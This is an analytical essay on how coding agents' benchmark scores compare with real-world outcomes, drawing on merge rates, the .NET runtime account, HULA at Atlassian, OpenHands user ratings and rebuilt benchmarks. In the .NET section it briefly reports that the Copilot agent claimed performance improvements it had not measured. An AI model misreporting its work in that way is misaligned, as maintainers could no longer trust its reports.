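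The ranking of the agents is less reliable, because they submit work at different stages. Copilot opens its pull request before it has written any code, so the data include its failures. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) explains that Codex, Cursor and Claude Code submit through the account of the developer who launched them. That developer can often look at the result first and discard it. The agents also worked mostly on different projects. Only 8.3% of the repositories with more than 100 stars received pull requests from more than one of the five, so differences between the agents' results partly reflect differences between maintainers.

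Other analyses rank the agents differently. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) puts Claude first. It estimates that the odds of a pull request being merged were 3.6 times as high for Claude as for Copilot and 1.9 times as high for Claude as for Codex, although chance could explain the difference between Claude and Codex.

Merge rates also vary by type of task. Projects merged 88.6% of Codex's documentation changes and 85.7% of Claude Code's, compared with 76.5% of people's. They merged every agent's new features and bug fixes less often than people's. Documentation made up 21.3% of Codex's pull requests but only 7.8% of people's, which raised Codex's overall rate. In *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026), Codex averaged 83% across types of task and Copilot 45%, so Codex's lead over Copilot doesn't come from documentation alone.

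Half of Codex's merged pull requests were merged within about 18 minutes of being opened. The developer may have read the patch carefully before submitting it, or nobody may have read it. GitHub shows no review for 58.2% of the agents' pull requests and 75.3% of people's, so merging without a recorded review was normal in these projects before agents arrived.

### Why a merge rate is not a resolve rate

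Li and colleagues see a large gap between benchmark and real-world performance, because the merge rates they report are well below the best agents' scores on SWE-bench Verified at the time, which were above 70%. There may well be a gap, but the difference between the two percentages doesn't measure it.

The merge rate for agents' pull requests can be higher than the agents could achieve alone. Developers hand over the tasks they expect an agent to manage, correct the patches before submitting them or during review, and may never submit the hopeless ones. Some projects also merge pull requests without reading them closely. A benchmark, by contrast, gives every agent the same tasks, allows no help and counts every failure.

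Other factors lower the merge rate. A project may close a good patch because someone else fixed the problem first or because priorities changed. Maintainers also reject code for faults that tests don't detect. METR avoided most of these complications in its blinded review of benchmark patches by giving maintainers first drafts on fixed tasks, but because the tasks were fixed, the review could not measure how agents do on the work that developers choose to give them.

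### The same developers with and without Claude Code

*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 567 pull requests made with Claude Code against 567 that the same developers had submitted to the same projects without it. Using the same developers helps allow for skill, since skilled developers may get more of their work merged whatever tools they use. The Claude Code pull requests date from February to April 2025. To find enough matches, the researchers had to include human pull requests from as far back as April 2024, and they still dropped 176 Claude Code pull requests that had no match.

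| | With Claude Code | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Merged | 83.8% | 91.0% |
| Merged without further commits, of those merged | 54.9% | 58.5% |
| Merged without further commits, of all submitted | 46.0% | 53.3% |
| Median time to merge | 1.23 hours | 1.04 hours |
| Median lines added in the first version | 48 | 24 |

The difference in merge rates is statistically significant, but the difference in how many merged pull requests needed revision is not. Those that were revised had a median of two extra commits in both groups. The revision figures leave out corrections the developer made before submitting, which matters more for Claude Code because its first draft is often not what the developer submits. The median time to merge was about an hour with or without Claude Code, so many of these patches probably had little review.

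The researchers read the revisions to 214 of Claude Code's merged pull requests. Bugs were the most common subject (47.7%), followed by documentation (29.0%), code structure (27.1%) and style (23.4%). In one case, the code treated failed file operations as warnings when they should have stopped the program. The researchers did not categorize revisions to human pull requests, so the figures don't show whether Claude Code's pull requests had more bugs than human ones. Claude co-authored later commits in 41.1% of the revised pull requests, so developers often had the agent correct its own work.

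Of the 92 rejected pull requests made with Claude Code, 59 were closed without explanation. Among the other 33, the most common reason was that the project had chosen a different solution (11). Five existed only to trigger automated checks, three were too large to review and three were obsolete. Only four were closed for technical faults, including one with "some hallucinations" that broke the user interface. Watanabe and colleagues conclude that the project's circumstances explain most rejections better than flaws in the code do. This conclusion goes beyond the evidence, because a maintainer who finds a patch worthless may well close it without comment.

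### Ten months in the .NET runtime

The most detailed account from a single project comes from Stephen Toub, who works on .NET at Microsoft. The .NET runtime is the software that runs programs written in C# and related languages, and its repository has about 14 million lines. Between 19 May 2025 and 22 March 2026, maintainers asked GitHub's Copilot cloud agent for 878 pull requests. They merged 535, closed 253 without merging them, and left 90 open. The merge rate, excluding open ones, was 67.9%, compared with 87.1% for Microsoft employees and 79.7% for outside contributors.

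Toub warns against comparing these groups directly, because the maintainers gave the agent smaller and better-defined tasks and kept the hard ones for themselves. The agent's rate was lower in spite of this advantage. It also varied a good deal with the kind of task:

| Kind of task | Pull requests | Merge rate |
|---|---|---|
| Removing or cleaning up code | 77 | 84.7% |
| Tests | 99 | 75.6% |
| Reorganising code | 86 | 69.7% |
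| Bug fixes | 317 | 69.4% |
| Documentation | 52 | 68.1% |
| Updates and upgrades | 44 | 67.4% |
| New features | 131 | 64.5% |
| Performance | 46 | 54.5% |
| Other | 26 | 11.5% |

Clean-up work suits the agent because the goal is clear and the work is mostly repetitive. Performance work requires measurement, and the agent tended to claim improvements it had not measured. The team later taught it to use an existing tool that runs speed tests on dedicated machines.

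The agent's merge rate was 41.7% in the first month. A firewall blocked the packages the agent needed to build the code, and it had no instructions for building such a complicated project, so it was submitting code it had never compiled. The merge rate was 38.1% before the team first changed the setup and 69% afterwards. Toub concludes from this that preparation matters more than the model.

The explanation is convincing for the early failures, since nobody can work well on code they can't build. But the first figure is based on very few pull requests (it is consistent with 8 merged out of 21), and better setup was not the only later change. The monthly rate was still around 60% from August to October, then rose to about 70% and stayed there until March. Over those months the instructions and the models both improved, and the maintainers learned which tasks to hand over, so the monthly rates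 don't show how much each change contributed.

**Help from people.** Maintainers added commits of their own to 52% of the agent's merged pull requests. Only 10.3% of merged human pull requests contained commits from someone other than the author. Toub's counts make it possible to work out how much the agent did without such help:

```
merged or closed:                        535 + 253 = 788
merged:                                  535 / 788 ≈ 68%
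merged without commits from a person:    255 / 788 ≈ 32%
merged with no changes after feedback:   158 / 788 ≈ 20%
```

Benchmarks give the agent no feedback, and in that respect the 20% is the figure closest to a resolve rate. The two still differ because reviewers ask for extra tests and tidier code that hidden tests would not require. Maintainers also found it quicker to make small fixes themselves, so the agent might have been able to finish more of the work alone.

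Of the pull requests that included commits from a person, 86.2% were merged, compared with 55.1% of the rest. Human help may account for only part of this difference, because maintainers are more likely to repair a patch that is nearly right than one they plan to close.

**Closed pull requests.** Toub had a language model sort the 253 closed pull requests by reason for closing. The largest group, 112, were drafts that expired after 30 days without activity. In 41 cases the agent had taken the wrong approach, and in 32 another pull request had replaced the agent's. The team rejected the design in 20 cases, and another 20 had been useful experiments.

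One closed pull request concerned regular expressions, which are patterns for searching text. The issue proposed that .NET reject an odd pattern it had always accepted. The agent made the change neatly but had to alter existing tests to do so. When Toub read those alterations, he realised that the old behaviour was deliberate and closed both the pull request and the issue. The pull request counts as a failure in the merge rate, although it settled an open issue and, by Toub's estimate, saved him several hours. SWE-bench has no tasks in which the right outcome is to reject the requested change.

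**Review time.** A merge rate also leaves out the time people spend reviewing the agent's work. During a flight in January 2026, Toub used his phone to start nine pull requests, and the team eventually merged seven. He estimates that the nine gave reviewers five to nine hours of work, and three were still open a week later. Across the whole period, the agent's merged pull requests received a median of 10 comments, compared with 7 for people's.

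Microsoft owns GitHub and sells Copilot, so it has an interest in a good result. Toub and one colleague also started about 28% of the agent's pull requests, but less practised users did nearly as well. The ten heaviest users had a merge rate of 69.2%, compared with 66.1% for the other 60. The agent's merge rates ranged from 64.8% to 79.7% across seven Microsoft repositories, including this one.

### HULA at Atlassian in 2024

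Atlassian, which makes the issue tracker Jira, published results for an agent called HULA on both SWE-bench Verified and its own employees' open work. The results are dated, since HULA used GPT-4 and the trial ran from July to September 2024, but few other studies have measured the same agent in both settings.

*Human-In-the-Loop Software Development Agents* (Takerngsaksiri, Pasuksmit and colleagues, 2024) describes a coding agent called HULA. An engineer chose a work item in Jira, and HULA proposed which files to change and how. The engineer could edit this plan before approving it. HULA then wrote the code, checked it with tools such as compilers, and revised it if the engineer asked. The engineer could then submit the code as a pull request for colleagues to review.

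Without human help, HULA resolved 31% of SWE-bench Verified, close to the agent in sixth place on the public ranking at the time. On employees' work items, most of the drop-off came after HULA had written the code:

| Stage | Work items | Share of previous stage | Share of all work items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer started HULA | 663 | | 100% |
| HULA produced a plan | 527 | 79% | 79% |
| Engineer approved the plan | 433 | 82% | 65% |
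| HULA produced code | 376 | 87% | 57% |
| Engineer submitted a pull request | 95 | 25% | 14% |
| Team merged it | 56 | 59% | 8% |

HULA therefore had a resolve rate of 31%, a merge rate of 59%, and merged pull requests for 8% of the work items on which engineers tried it. Researchers who could see only its pull requests, like those who use AIDev, would have found the 59% but missed the 281 cases in which HULA wrote code that the engineer did not submit.

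The 8% probably understates HULA's usefulness, because engineers could move its code to their own branch and finish the work there, and some may only have been trying out a new tool. In a survey of 109 users, 33% agreed that the code solved their task, and 61% found it easy to understand and modify. Atlassian's *Introducing HULA* reports that engineers picked simple work items and that about 900 pull requests had been merged by 2025.

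Atlassian's work items were harder than benchmark issues. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues compared 369 of the company's finished work items with SWE-bench Verified. The median description at Atlassian was about a quarter as long (75 tokens against 295), and the median human solution was nearly six times as long (1,275 tokens against 220). HULA identified exactly the right files for 84% of the benchmark issues but only 15% of the company's. The researchers suggest that Atlassian's teams settle many details in meetings and chats, so a Jira item may be just one line, which doesn't give an agent the background knowledge its author took for granted.

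The company's work items also came without tests. The researchers instead had GPT-4 judge how closely HULA's code resembled the human solution, and it rated the similarity high for 45% of the benchmark issues and 30% of the work items. Similarity is a weak substitute for tests, since a correct patch can look quite different from the human one. Pasuksmit, Takerngsaksiri and colleagues later reported 37.2% on SWE-bench Verified in *Human-In-The-Loop Software Development Agents* (2025), but said that writing tests for Jira items remained laborious because many do not correspond to any single test.

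### Repairs and reverts after the merge

A merged patch can still be wrong, as the pandas correlation fix was. In studies of how long code survives, Rahman and colleagues found little sign that projects replace agents' code sooner than people's. But projects replace code for many reasons, and replacing it to add a feature is less worrying than replacing it to fix a bug.

Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, tried to separate these reasons. They followed code in 182 repositories from May 2025 to May 2026 and sorted later commits by purpose. Agents' lines and people's lines changed at similar rates overall, but corrections, such as bug fixes and reverts, were 46% more frequent for agents' lines. Maintenance of agents' code was about 6% higher for every additional 10 percentage points of a project's pull requests that were merged without review. Projects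 with less review may also have had weaker tests or less experienced developers, so more review would not necessarily remove the difference.

The higher correction rate is plausible but not settled, because it depends on which commits count as corrections. Rahman and colleagues applied the same design to AIDev data and found that the result changed with the classification method. Keyword rules for commit messages agreed poorly with human labels (0.38, where 1 is perfect), while language models agreed much better (0.69 to 0.72). Xia and Miller relied mainly on keyword rules and used a language model for unclear cases. In their own check of 100 commits, this combination agreed very closely with a person's labels (0.94).

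Reverts are easier to identify, since the project removes the whole change. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed 26,283 merged pull requests for 90 days. Projects reverted Codex's pull requests about half as often as those by humans, and Devin's about 1.3 times as often. Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code showed no clear difference from humans. The Copilot result is consistent with the Microsoft account, in which the .NET team reverted 3 of Copilot's 535 merged pull requests (0.6%) and 33 of 4,251 others (0.8%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

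Many faults lead to a repair instead of a revert. A separate study led by Takerngsaksiri, which Rahman and colleagues summarise, looked for a later pull request that fixed a fault in the same file within 30 days. It found one for 3.68% of agents' pull requests, and the odds of such a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' pull requests as for people's.

These comparisons cover only merged code. Projects in AIDev merged a smaller share of agents' pull requests than of people's, so the agents' merged code was selected more strictly. If that code needs about as much later repair as people's merged code, or somewhat more, the pull requests that agents submitted were probably worse on average than people's.

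## OpenHands user ratings compared with benchmark rankings

Merge rates in AIDev don't show which agent is better, because the agents did different work. A company that runs an agent can avoid this problem by randomly assigning users' conversations to different models. In *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2026) did this with OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. Most of them work at the company behind it. They asked users to rate the agent's work and checked whether models with higher ratings also had higher benchmark scores.

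### One to five stars

The study covers more than 36,000 sessions from about 15,000 people, who used OpenHands through a website for their own work. Most were fixing bugs or writing programs from scratch, and the median session had 10 user messages.

Each new conversation was randomly assigned to one of two versions of the agent and kept that version if the user returned to it. One test compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Sonnet 4, and a later one compared Claude Sonnet 4 with GPT-5. Two more tests changed the harness but kept the model the same. Each test ran for two to three weeks.

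Whenever the agent stopped working, users saw a prompt in the chat window to rate its performance from one to five stars. If a user rated several stretches of work in one session, the researchers averaged the ratings. Users rated only about 5% of sessions. These 1,747 sessions came from nearly 1,000 users and had an average rating of 4.07 stars.

### How PULSE uses the unrated sessions

With so few ratings, only a large difference between two models can be distinguished from chance. The researchers' method, PULSE, is designed to also use the 95% of sessions without ratings.

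A language model first reads the user's messages and records the user's mood, the type of task and any sign of seven problems, such as a misunderstood request or unfinished code. The session log adds the number of messages and actions such as commits, for a total of 15 features. A random forest, a statistical model that averages many decision trees, then learns from the rated sessions how these features relate to stars, and predicts a rating for every session. For each version of the agent, PULSE combines the ratings and the predictions:

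```
estimate = average rating
           + λ × (average prediction for unrated sessions
                  − average prediction for rated sessions)
```

The part in brackets estimates how far the unrated sessions differ from the rated ones. The weight λ depends on how closely the predictions follow the ratings, and is close to zero if they are useless. With invented figures and λ = 0.5:

```
agent A:   4.1 + 0.5 × (4.0 − 4.2) = 4.0
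agent B:   3.8 + 0.5 × (3.9 − 3.9) = 3.8
```

A leads by 0.3 stars in the ratings alone and by 0.2 in the corrected estimate. The rated sessions correct the random forest's bias. If it predicted half a star too many for every session, both averages in the brackets would rise by 0.5 and the estimate would stay the same.

The method assumes that rated and unrated sessions come from the same population, but users chose whether to rate. Rated sessions had noticeably more user messages than unrated ones, though they differed little on the other features. If people who gave up on one model tended to close the window without rating it, that model's average would be too high, even with random assignment.

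The predictions are also weak. Their correlation with users' ratings was 0.29, which still beat language models that read the whole session and guessed the rating (0.14 to 0.23). A correlation of 0.29 should make the confidence intervals only slightly narrower. If r is the correlation, n the number of rated sessions and N the number of unrated ones, the best choice of λ gives:

```
width relative to ratings alone = √(1 − r² × N / (N + n))
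with r = 0.29 and N = 20n:        √(1 − 0.084 × 0.95) ≈ 0.96
```

That is a reduction of about 4%. Chen and colleagues report reductions of 26% to 65% in three of their four tests. By the same formula, the 61.5% reduction for the two Claude models would require a correlation of about 0.95.

Overfitting could explain the difference. A random forest's predictions closely match the ratings it was trained on, so using them for those same sessions would make the intervals too narrow. Logistic regression, a simpler method that overfits less, narrowed the intervals by 2.8% to 5.5%, about as much as the formula predicts. Relying on the ratings alone is therefore safer.

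### Claude Sonnet 4 ahead of GPT-5

| Change to the agent | Ratings alone | With PULSE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4 | +3.9% (−4.0 to +11.8) | +5.0% (+2.0 to +8.1) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 to GPT-5 | −7.5% (−13.6 to −1.3) | −6.9% (−11.6 to −2.1) |
| No visible plan to visible plan | +5.3% (−0.3 to +10.9) | +3.1% (+1.4 to +4.9) |

Users rated Claude Sonnet 4 above GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If the percentages are relative to the average rating, its lead over GPT-5 was about 0.3 stars. That lead is statistically significant with or without PULSE. The lead over Claude 3.7 Sonnet is significant only with PULSE, and would not be if PULSE narrowed the confidence interval by only 4%.

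Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice of model matters more to users than changes to the harness, but the evidence for this is thin. By the ratings alone, showing users the agent's plan helped slightly more than upgrading from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4. In the fourth test, changing how soon the harness summarises older messages made no clear difference.

### Seven types of task

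To compare user ratings with benchmarks, the researchers sorted rated sessions into seven task types and matched each type to a benchmark. For example, they matched fixing codebase issues to SWE-bench. In the table, a positive number means the newer model did better.

| Type of task | Claude 3.7 to 4: ratings | Claude 3.7 to 4: benchmark | Claude 4 to GPT-5: ratings | Claude 4 to GPT-5: benchmark |
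|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing code | +24.2 | +22.8 | +4.0 | +21.8 |
| Fixing automated checks | +20.0 | −4.4 | +24.1 | +28.9 |
| Fixing codebase issues | +15.7 | +12.4 | +7.5 | +1.8 |
| Fixing underspecified issues | +14.1 | +9.7 | −6.1 | +15.8 |
| Research | +11.6 | 0.0 | −7.8 | +14.6 |
| Administrative tasks | +4.1 | +2.3 | −4.6 | −0.8 |
| Writing code from scratch | +0.6 | −5.5 | −17.9 | +19.0 |

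GPT-5 beat Claude Sonnet 4 on six of the seven benchmarks, while users preferred Claude Sonnet 4 on four of the seven types of task. Even so, users preferred the model with the higher benchmark score in four of the seven comparisons.

On fixing codebase issues, one of those four, users and SWE-bench both favoured GPT-5 over Claude Sonnet 4, and Claude Sonnet 4 over Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The paper's text names testing and administrative tasks as the areas of closest agreement and remarks that neither is standard bug fixing, but the rankings for codebase issues also agree in both comparisons. In this study, SWE-bench and users therefore never ranked two models in opposite orders on the kind of work SWE-bench covers.

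The abstract nevertheless describes an "anti-correlation" between ratings and benchmarks for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5. The paper gives this correlation as −0.18 in one place and −0.11 in another, but I get +0.30 from the seven pairs of figures it prints. The same calculation for the two Claude models gives 0.63, close to the published 0.66. Leaving out the row on automated checks changes +0.30 to −0.35, so seven points are too few to establish even the sign. The correlation also doesn't measure whether the model users prefer scores higher on benchmarks. It would be +1 if GPT-5's lead on every benchmark were exactly 20 points greater than its lead in the corresponding rating, even if users had preferred Claude Sonnet 4 every time.

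Most of the individual differences are also uncertain. The overall comparison with GPT-5 used 150 ratings per model and had a margin of error of about 6 points either way. Some types of task had as few as 35 ratings. With 35 ratings per model, the margin would be about 13 points, or wider if the 35 covered both models. GPT-5's 7.5% lead on codebase issues could easily be due to chance.

Its lead on SWE-bench could also be due to chance. A 1.8-point lead on SWE-bench Verified would be nine tasks. In *Coding Agents Have Converged*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested every neighbouring pair among the benchmark's top thirty entries and found no statistically significant differences. Both measures are therefore compatible with a tie on codebase issues.

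The ratings conflict most clearly with the benchmark on writing code from scratch, where GPT-5 was 19 points ahead on the benchmark but 17.9% behind in the ratings. The two may be measuring different work. The benchmark, Commit0, has agents write software libraries, while a session pictured in the paper produced a website with a login page, where the user can see at once whether the result looks right. Writing code from scratch was one of the most common kinds of request, so it probably accounts for much of GPT-5's lower overall rating. Users who mostly fixed bugs in existing code might have preferred GPT-5.

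### What users reward with stars

A user's rating can reflect things that hidden tests don't measure, such as whether the agent understood a vague request, explained itself clearly or made the user wait. GPT-5 ran at high reasoning effort, which usually makes a model slower, and the study cannot separate annoyance at waiting from dissatisfaction with the code.

A higher benchmark score can come with habits that users dislike. In *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update*, Baronio, Pan and colleagues (2026) describe an unfinished version of Cognition's model that scored 11% higher on SWE-Bench Pro than its predecessor but overthought problems and checked its own work excessively. They treat these habits as a flaw in the "user experience".

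The session records from OpenHands are hard to interpret. The language model flagged each of the seven problems less often in rated sessions with GPT-5 than in those with Claude Sonnet 4, even though GPT-5 had lower ratings. It found signs of a misunderstood request in 18% of GPT-5 sessions, compared with 28% for Claude Sonnet 4, and of unfinished work in 35%, compared with 46%. However, the language model looked for complaints in the users' messages, and users sent GPT-5 fewer messages (13.5 per session, compared with 19.2), so there were fewer places for a complaint to appear.

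Chen and colleagues suggest that users wrote less because they gave up sooner, though they might instead have finished sooner. Code was pushed to a shared repository in 45% of the GPT-5 sessions and 61% of the others, which gives some support to the idea that users gave up. But pushing code correlated only weakly with satisfaction (0.12).

Ratings also cannot show whether the code was correct, because users give them when the agent stops, before later bugs can appear. An average of 4.07 stars therefore cannot be converted into a success rate and compared with a resolve rate. The study can rank models by user satisfaction, at least for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, but it does not show which model completed more tasks correctly.

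Several of the same researchers later moved away from ratings. In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) call them "subjective and noisy" and instead use merges and the share of an agent's code that survives into the final patch. They trained a model to judge from a session's record whether the work had succeeded. When trained only on benchmark-style tasks, the model predicted real outcomes no better than chance (0.5), scoring 0.48 for merges and 0.45 for code survival. The best versions that were also trained on real sessions scored 0.64 and 0.69.

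Wang and colleagues conclude that passing tests is a poor guide to real outcomes. Their result is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the benchmark-trained model also did badly on benchmarks and may have learned little. When picking the best of eight attempts at a SWE-bench task, it chose a successful one 45.6% of the time, compared with 57.9% for a random choice.

### Newer models and larger samples

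The three models in the OpenHands tests are long out of date, but companies that serve newer ones still report a mismatch. According to Anthropic, Cursor's evaluation team noticed that public benchmark scores no longer matched developers' reactions and built its own benchmark from its engineers' sessions. Jain, in *How we compare model quality in Cursor*, writes that the Cursor benchmark's rankings match measurements from live use more closely than public benchmarks do. Cursor is assessing its own product, however, and gives no figure for the agreement.

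Arena, a company that ranks AI models by users' experiences with them, is a larger public source. In its Agent Mode, users bring their own tasks and Arena assigns the model at random, as OpenHands did. Arena combines four signals instead of using star ratings: whether users confirm that a task is done, whether they praise or complain, whether the agent's response to a correction satisfies them, and how often the agent causes command-line errors.

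*SWE-WhatIf* compares Arena's ranking of five recent models with their order on DeepSWE, the benchmark of original tasks on which agents work alone.

| Model | Rank among Arena's users | Rank on DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1 | 3 (tied) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 3 | 2 |
| Kimi K3 | 4 | 3 (tied) |
| GPT-6 Luna | 5 | 5 |

The two rankings agree on seven of the ten possible pairs of models and disagree on two. The remaining pair is tied on DeepSWE. Both disagreements involve Claude Opus 5.5, which users ranked higher than the benchmark did. The rank correlation is 0.53, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Two rankings based on simulated users came closer to Arena's, at 0.60 and 0.80, but with five models, the difference between those two values is a single pair.

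Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) had grown to 69 models and more than a million sessions by 22 November. Claude Fable 5.2 led by a wide margin, followed by Claude Opus 5.5, with GPT-6 Astra in eighth place. These three models rank in the same order on FrontierCode 2.0. Fable 5.2's median task took an hour and cost $33, so Arena's users do not simply reward speed. Claude Sonnet 5.5 narrowly leads if the ranking counts only confirmed completions.

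The choice of measure can matter even more. *CodeReviewBench* (2026) ranks tools that comment on pull requests both by whether developers act on the comments and by whether the comments match problems that experts found in a fixed set of 50 pull requests. The two rankings agree fairly well on precision, the share of a tool's comments that are worthwhile (correlation 0.69), but not on a score that also counts how many of the problems a tool found (−0.05).

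## Benchmarks rebuilt from observed developer requests

Real use differs from a benchmark in many ways, since developers write short requests, add requirements later, edit the code themselves, and mix bug fixes with questions. When users and a benchmark rank two models differently, as happened in the OpenHands study, it is impossible to tell from the ratings which of these differences is responsible. In 2026 several research groups tried to find out by adding one observed habit at a time to tasks that already had tests. The repository and the tests stay the same, so a change in the resolve rate larger than chance would produce must come from how the request is presented to the agent.

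### What developers leave out of a request

*RealSWE* first compares real requests with benchmark problems. The researchers took the first message of each session in an early version of SWE-chat and kept the 1,589 that asked for new code or debugging. They then removed 871, mostly text that an agent or another tool had produced, which left 718 requests that developers had typed themselves. They used a language model to identify the kinds of information in each of these requests and in each of 1,229 problems from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro.

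A bare request names only the failure or the feature wanted, perhaps with stray details such as a link or a date. Of the developers' requests, 88% were bare, compared with 7% of the benchmark problems. The developers also wrote 87% of their requests in a casual style, while 94% of the benchmark problems were formal.

The 88% applies only to what developers type. Among the messages that the researchers removed were 523 plans written by Claude Code, which developers had used to open a session. These are detailed requests, even though a person did not write them. Counting them reduces the share of bare requests to about half:

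```
bare requests:                    0.88 × 718 ≈ 632
share with the plans included:    632 / (718 + 523) ≈ 51%
```

Leaving the plans out makes sense in a study of how people write, but an agent still receives them. The developers Park and colleagues observed in 2026 prepared such plans before letting an agent start.

### The same tasks with less information

To test the effect of bare requests, the researchers had GPT-5.4 sort the text of each benchmark problem into categories. It divided bug reports into the problem, the desired behaviour, the steps to reproduce it, the software environment, and anything else. It divided feature requests into the feature, the motivation for it, and anything else. The model moved sentences without rewriting them, so the researchers could remove one category and leave the others intact. In a separate step, it rewrote the text in a casual style but kept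 code and error messages unchanged.

This design needs problems with text in every category. Only 403 qualified, and the researchers had to add the environment details to 101 of those. A second model, whose judgement they had compared with people's, rejected 22 for serious sorting errors. That left 381 tasks, 192 of them bug fixes and 189 feature requests. In the main test, about three quarters of the tasks consist of the problem alone and the rest add stray details, as in SWE-chat. One Django task becomes "Add a skip-checks option to the runserver command."

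Seven models attempted the original and the rewritten tasks in mini-SWE-agent, three times each. All seven scored lower on the rewritten tasks, by 4.0 to 8.0 percentage points and 6.4 on average. The best model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, fell from 53.9% to 45.9%. Scores dropped more on bug fixes than on feature requests, by an average of 9.1 and 3.7 points respectively.

An earlier paper, *Saving SWE-Bench* (Garg, Steenhoek and Huang, 2025), also turned benchmark issues into messages like those developers write. According to *RealSWE*, that paper changed several properties of an issue together, so a lower score could come from the missing information, the new style or both. The newer benchmark lets researchers change each property separately. When they changed only the style, the average score on bug fixes stayed the same and the average on feature requests fell by 1.8 points, which could be due to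 chance.

The information mattered much more. With four of the models, the researchers started from the full text and removed one category at a time. The table's last column gives the average change in resolve rate at each step, in percentage points.

| Information | Developers' requests that include it | Benchmark problems that include it | Change when removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs: desired behaviour | 5% | 74% | −8.0 |
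| Bugs: steps to reproduce | 9% | 67% | −0.8 |
| Bugs: environment | 3% | 26% | +0.7 |
| Bugs: anything else | 27% | 48% | −1.8 |
| Features: motivation | 9% | 96% | −3.4 |
| Features: anything else | 30% | 53% | +0.7 |

Removing the desired behaviour caused a statistically significant loss for all four models, but removing the motivation did so for only one.

Steps to reproduce a bug hardly matter to coding agents, although Django's contributors close tickets that lack them. An agent can often run the code and find the failure itself, while only the user knows what should happen instead. The steps helped little even when the request left out the desired behaviour. Adding them to a bare request lowered DeepSeek V4 Pro's score by about 0.2 points and raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's by about 2.3, as calculated from the published figures.

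The practical advice is easy to follow. For example, a developer who reports that a function returns 1.2 should add that the result must never exceed 1.

### What a fall of 6.4 points measures

The researchers conclude that ordinary benchmark scores overstate how well agents handle real requests. That is probably right for an agent that gets one bare message and no second chance, but the size of the drop depends on the tests as well as the agent.

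A developer who types a bare request may accept any of several fixes. The hidden tests still check for the behaviour in the full description, so an agent can fail by making a reasonable choice that doesn't match it. This problem is probably worst in tasks from SWE-bench Pro. The researchers merged that benchmark's lists of requirements into the problem text, and for a bug, much of such a list counts as desired behaviour. Removing the desired behaviour therefore also removes requirements that people had added to make the tests fair. Deng and colleagues had already found that GPT-5 did far worse without the added text.

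The choice of tasks probably also makes the fall larger. Every selected bug report originally stated the desired behaviour, but about a quarter of all bug reports in the benchmark do not, so rewriting those would remove less information.

The evidence that bare requests change which model looks best is weak. MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth place to second, overtaking Qwen3.7 Plus, but finished only half a point ahead of it. The researchers report that the shift between these two models is statistically significant (p = 0.04). But the seven models form 21 pairs, and about one of those pairs would be expected to reach that level by chance.

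The test included none of the leading models of 2026, so it is also unclear whether a stronger model would guess the missing behaviour more often. It allows no follow-up, whereas a real developer can reply after getting the wrong fix.

### A simulated developer who replies

UserSWE, by Wu and colleagues at Tencent, adds those replies. Fifty of its 72 tasks come from existing benchmarks. The other 22 each combine two related issues from a project's history, and the agent learns of the second only after fixing the first. In one, a program produces the wrong launch command for a Docker package (Docker runs software in isolated environments). After the agent fixes that, the user notices that custom Docker options disappear.

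A language model plays the developer, within limits that the researchers fixed in advance. Each task has a pool of information that the simulated developer may reveal, including a vague and a precise description of the symptom and a right and a wrong guess about the cause. The simulated developer can give either description, and it can offer no cause, the right one, a wrong one that it drops when the agent argues against it, or a wrong one that it keeps until the agent produces evidence. These options combine into eight ways of speaking.

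The researchers took 20,859 sessions with a commercial coding assistant and measured how common each manner is in the 13,530 where code changed. Of these, 53% opened with a clear symptom and no suggested cause, 23% with a vague symptom and no cause, and 19% with a clear symptom and the right cause. They also measured how developers shift from one manner to another between messages. Before any agent starts a task, the program draws a sequence of manners from these frequencies, so every agent faces the same sequence.

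After each turn, the program runs the hidden tests. The simulated developer then answers the agent's question if it asked one, and otherwise reports the most serious remaining failure.

In one session, the simulated developer complained that a date object could not go into a JSON file and suggested an option that returned a string. The agent added one with a fixed format, and the tests failed. The developer then asked for a selectable format. The agent added that too, and the tests failed again. The developer didn't mention until the third message that the program still rejected calls using an argument named `pattern`, and the agent then succeeded. Its first two patches had done what the developer had asked for at the time.

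Hidden tests can fail a correct patch just because it uses a different function name. When this happens, UserSWE lets a model rewrite the test to match the patch. The rewritten test must pass on the patch and fail on the old code, and a second model must judge that it still checks the same behaviour. About half of the requested rewrites succeeded.

### Scores that depend on the number of turns

A success counts for more if it comes early. If K is the maximum number of turns and k is the number the agent used, its score for a solved task is:

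```
score = (K + 1 − k) / K

solved on turn 1 of 8:   (8 + 1 − 1) / 8 = 1.00
solved on turn 3 of 8:   (8 + 1 − 3) / 8 = 0.75
solved on turn 8 of 8:   (8 + 1 − 8) / 8 = 0.125
```

An unsolved task scores 0. A turn in which the agent changes no code counts as half a turn, so a useful question lowers the score less than a wrong patch does. The limit is eight turns for tasks with two issues and five for the rest, so a solution on turn 3 of a single-issue task scores 0.6.

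The table shows the share of tasks that the four highest-scoring agents and the lowest-scoring one had solved by various turns.

| Agent | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 4 | Turn 8 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 25.0% | 56.9% | 76.4% | 80.6% | 0.640 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 31.9% | 47.2% | 66.7% | 76.4% | 0.593 |
| Grok-4.6 | 18.1% | 43.1% | 66.7% | 80.6% | 0.569 |
| GPT-6-Astra | 12.5% | 38.9% | 70.8% | 81.9% | 0.561 |
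| Kimi K3 | 18.1% | 27.8% | 44.4% | 56.9% | 0.391 |

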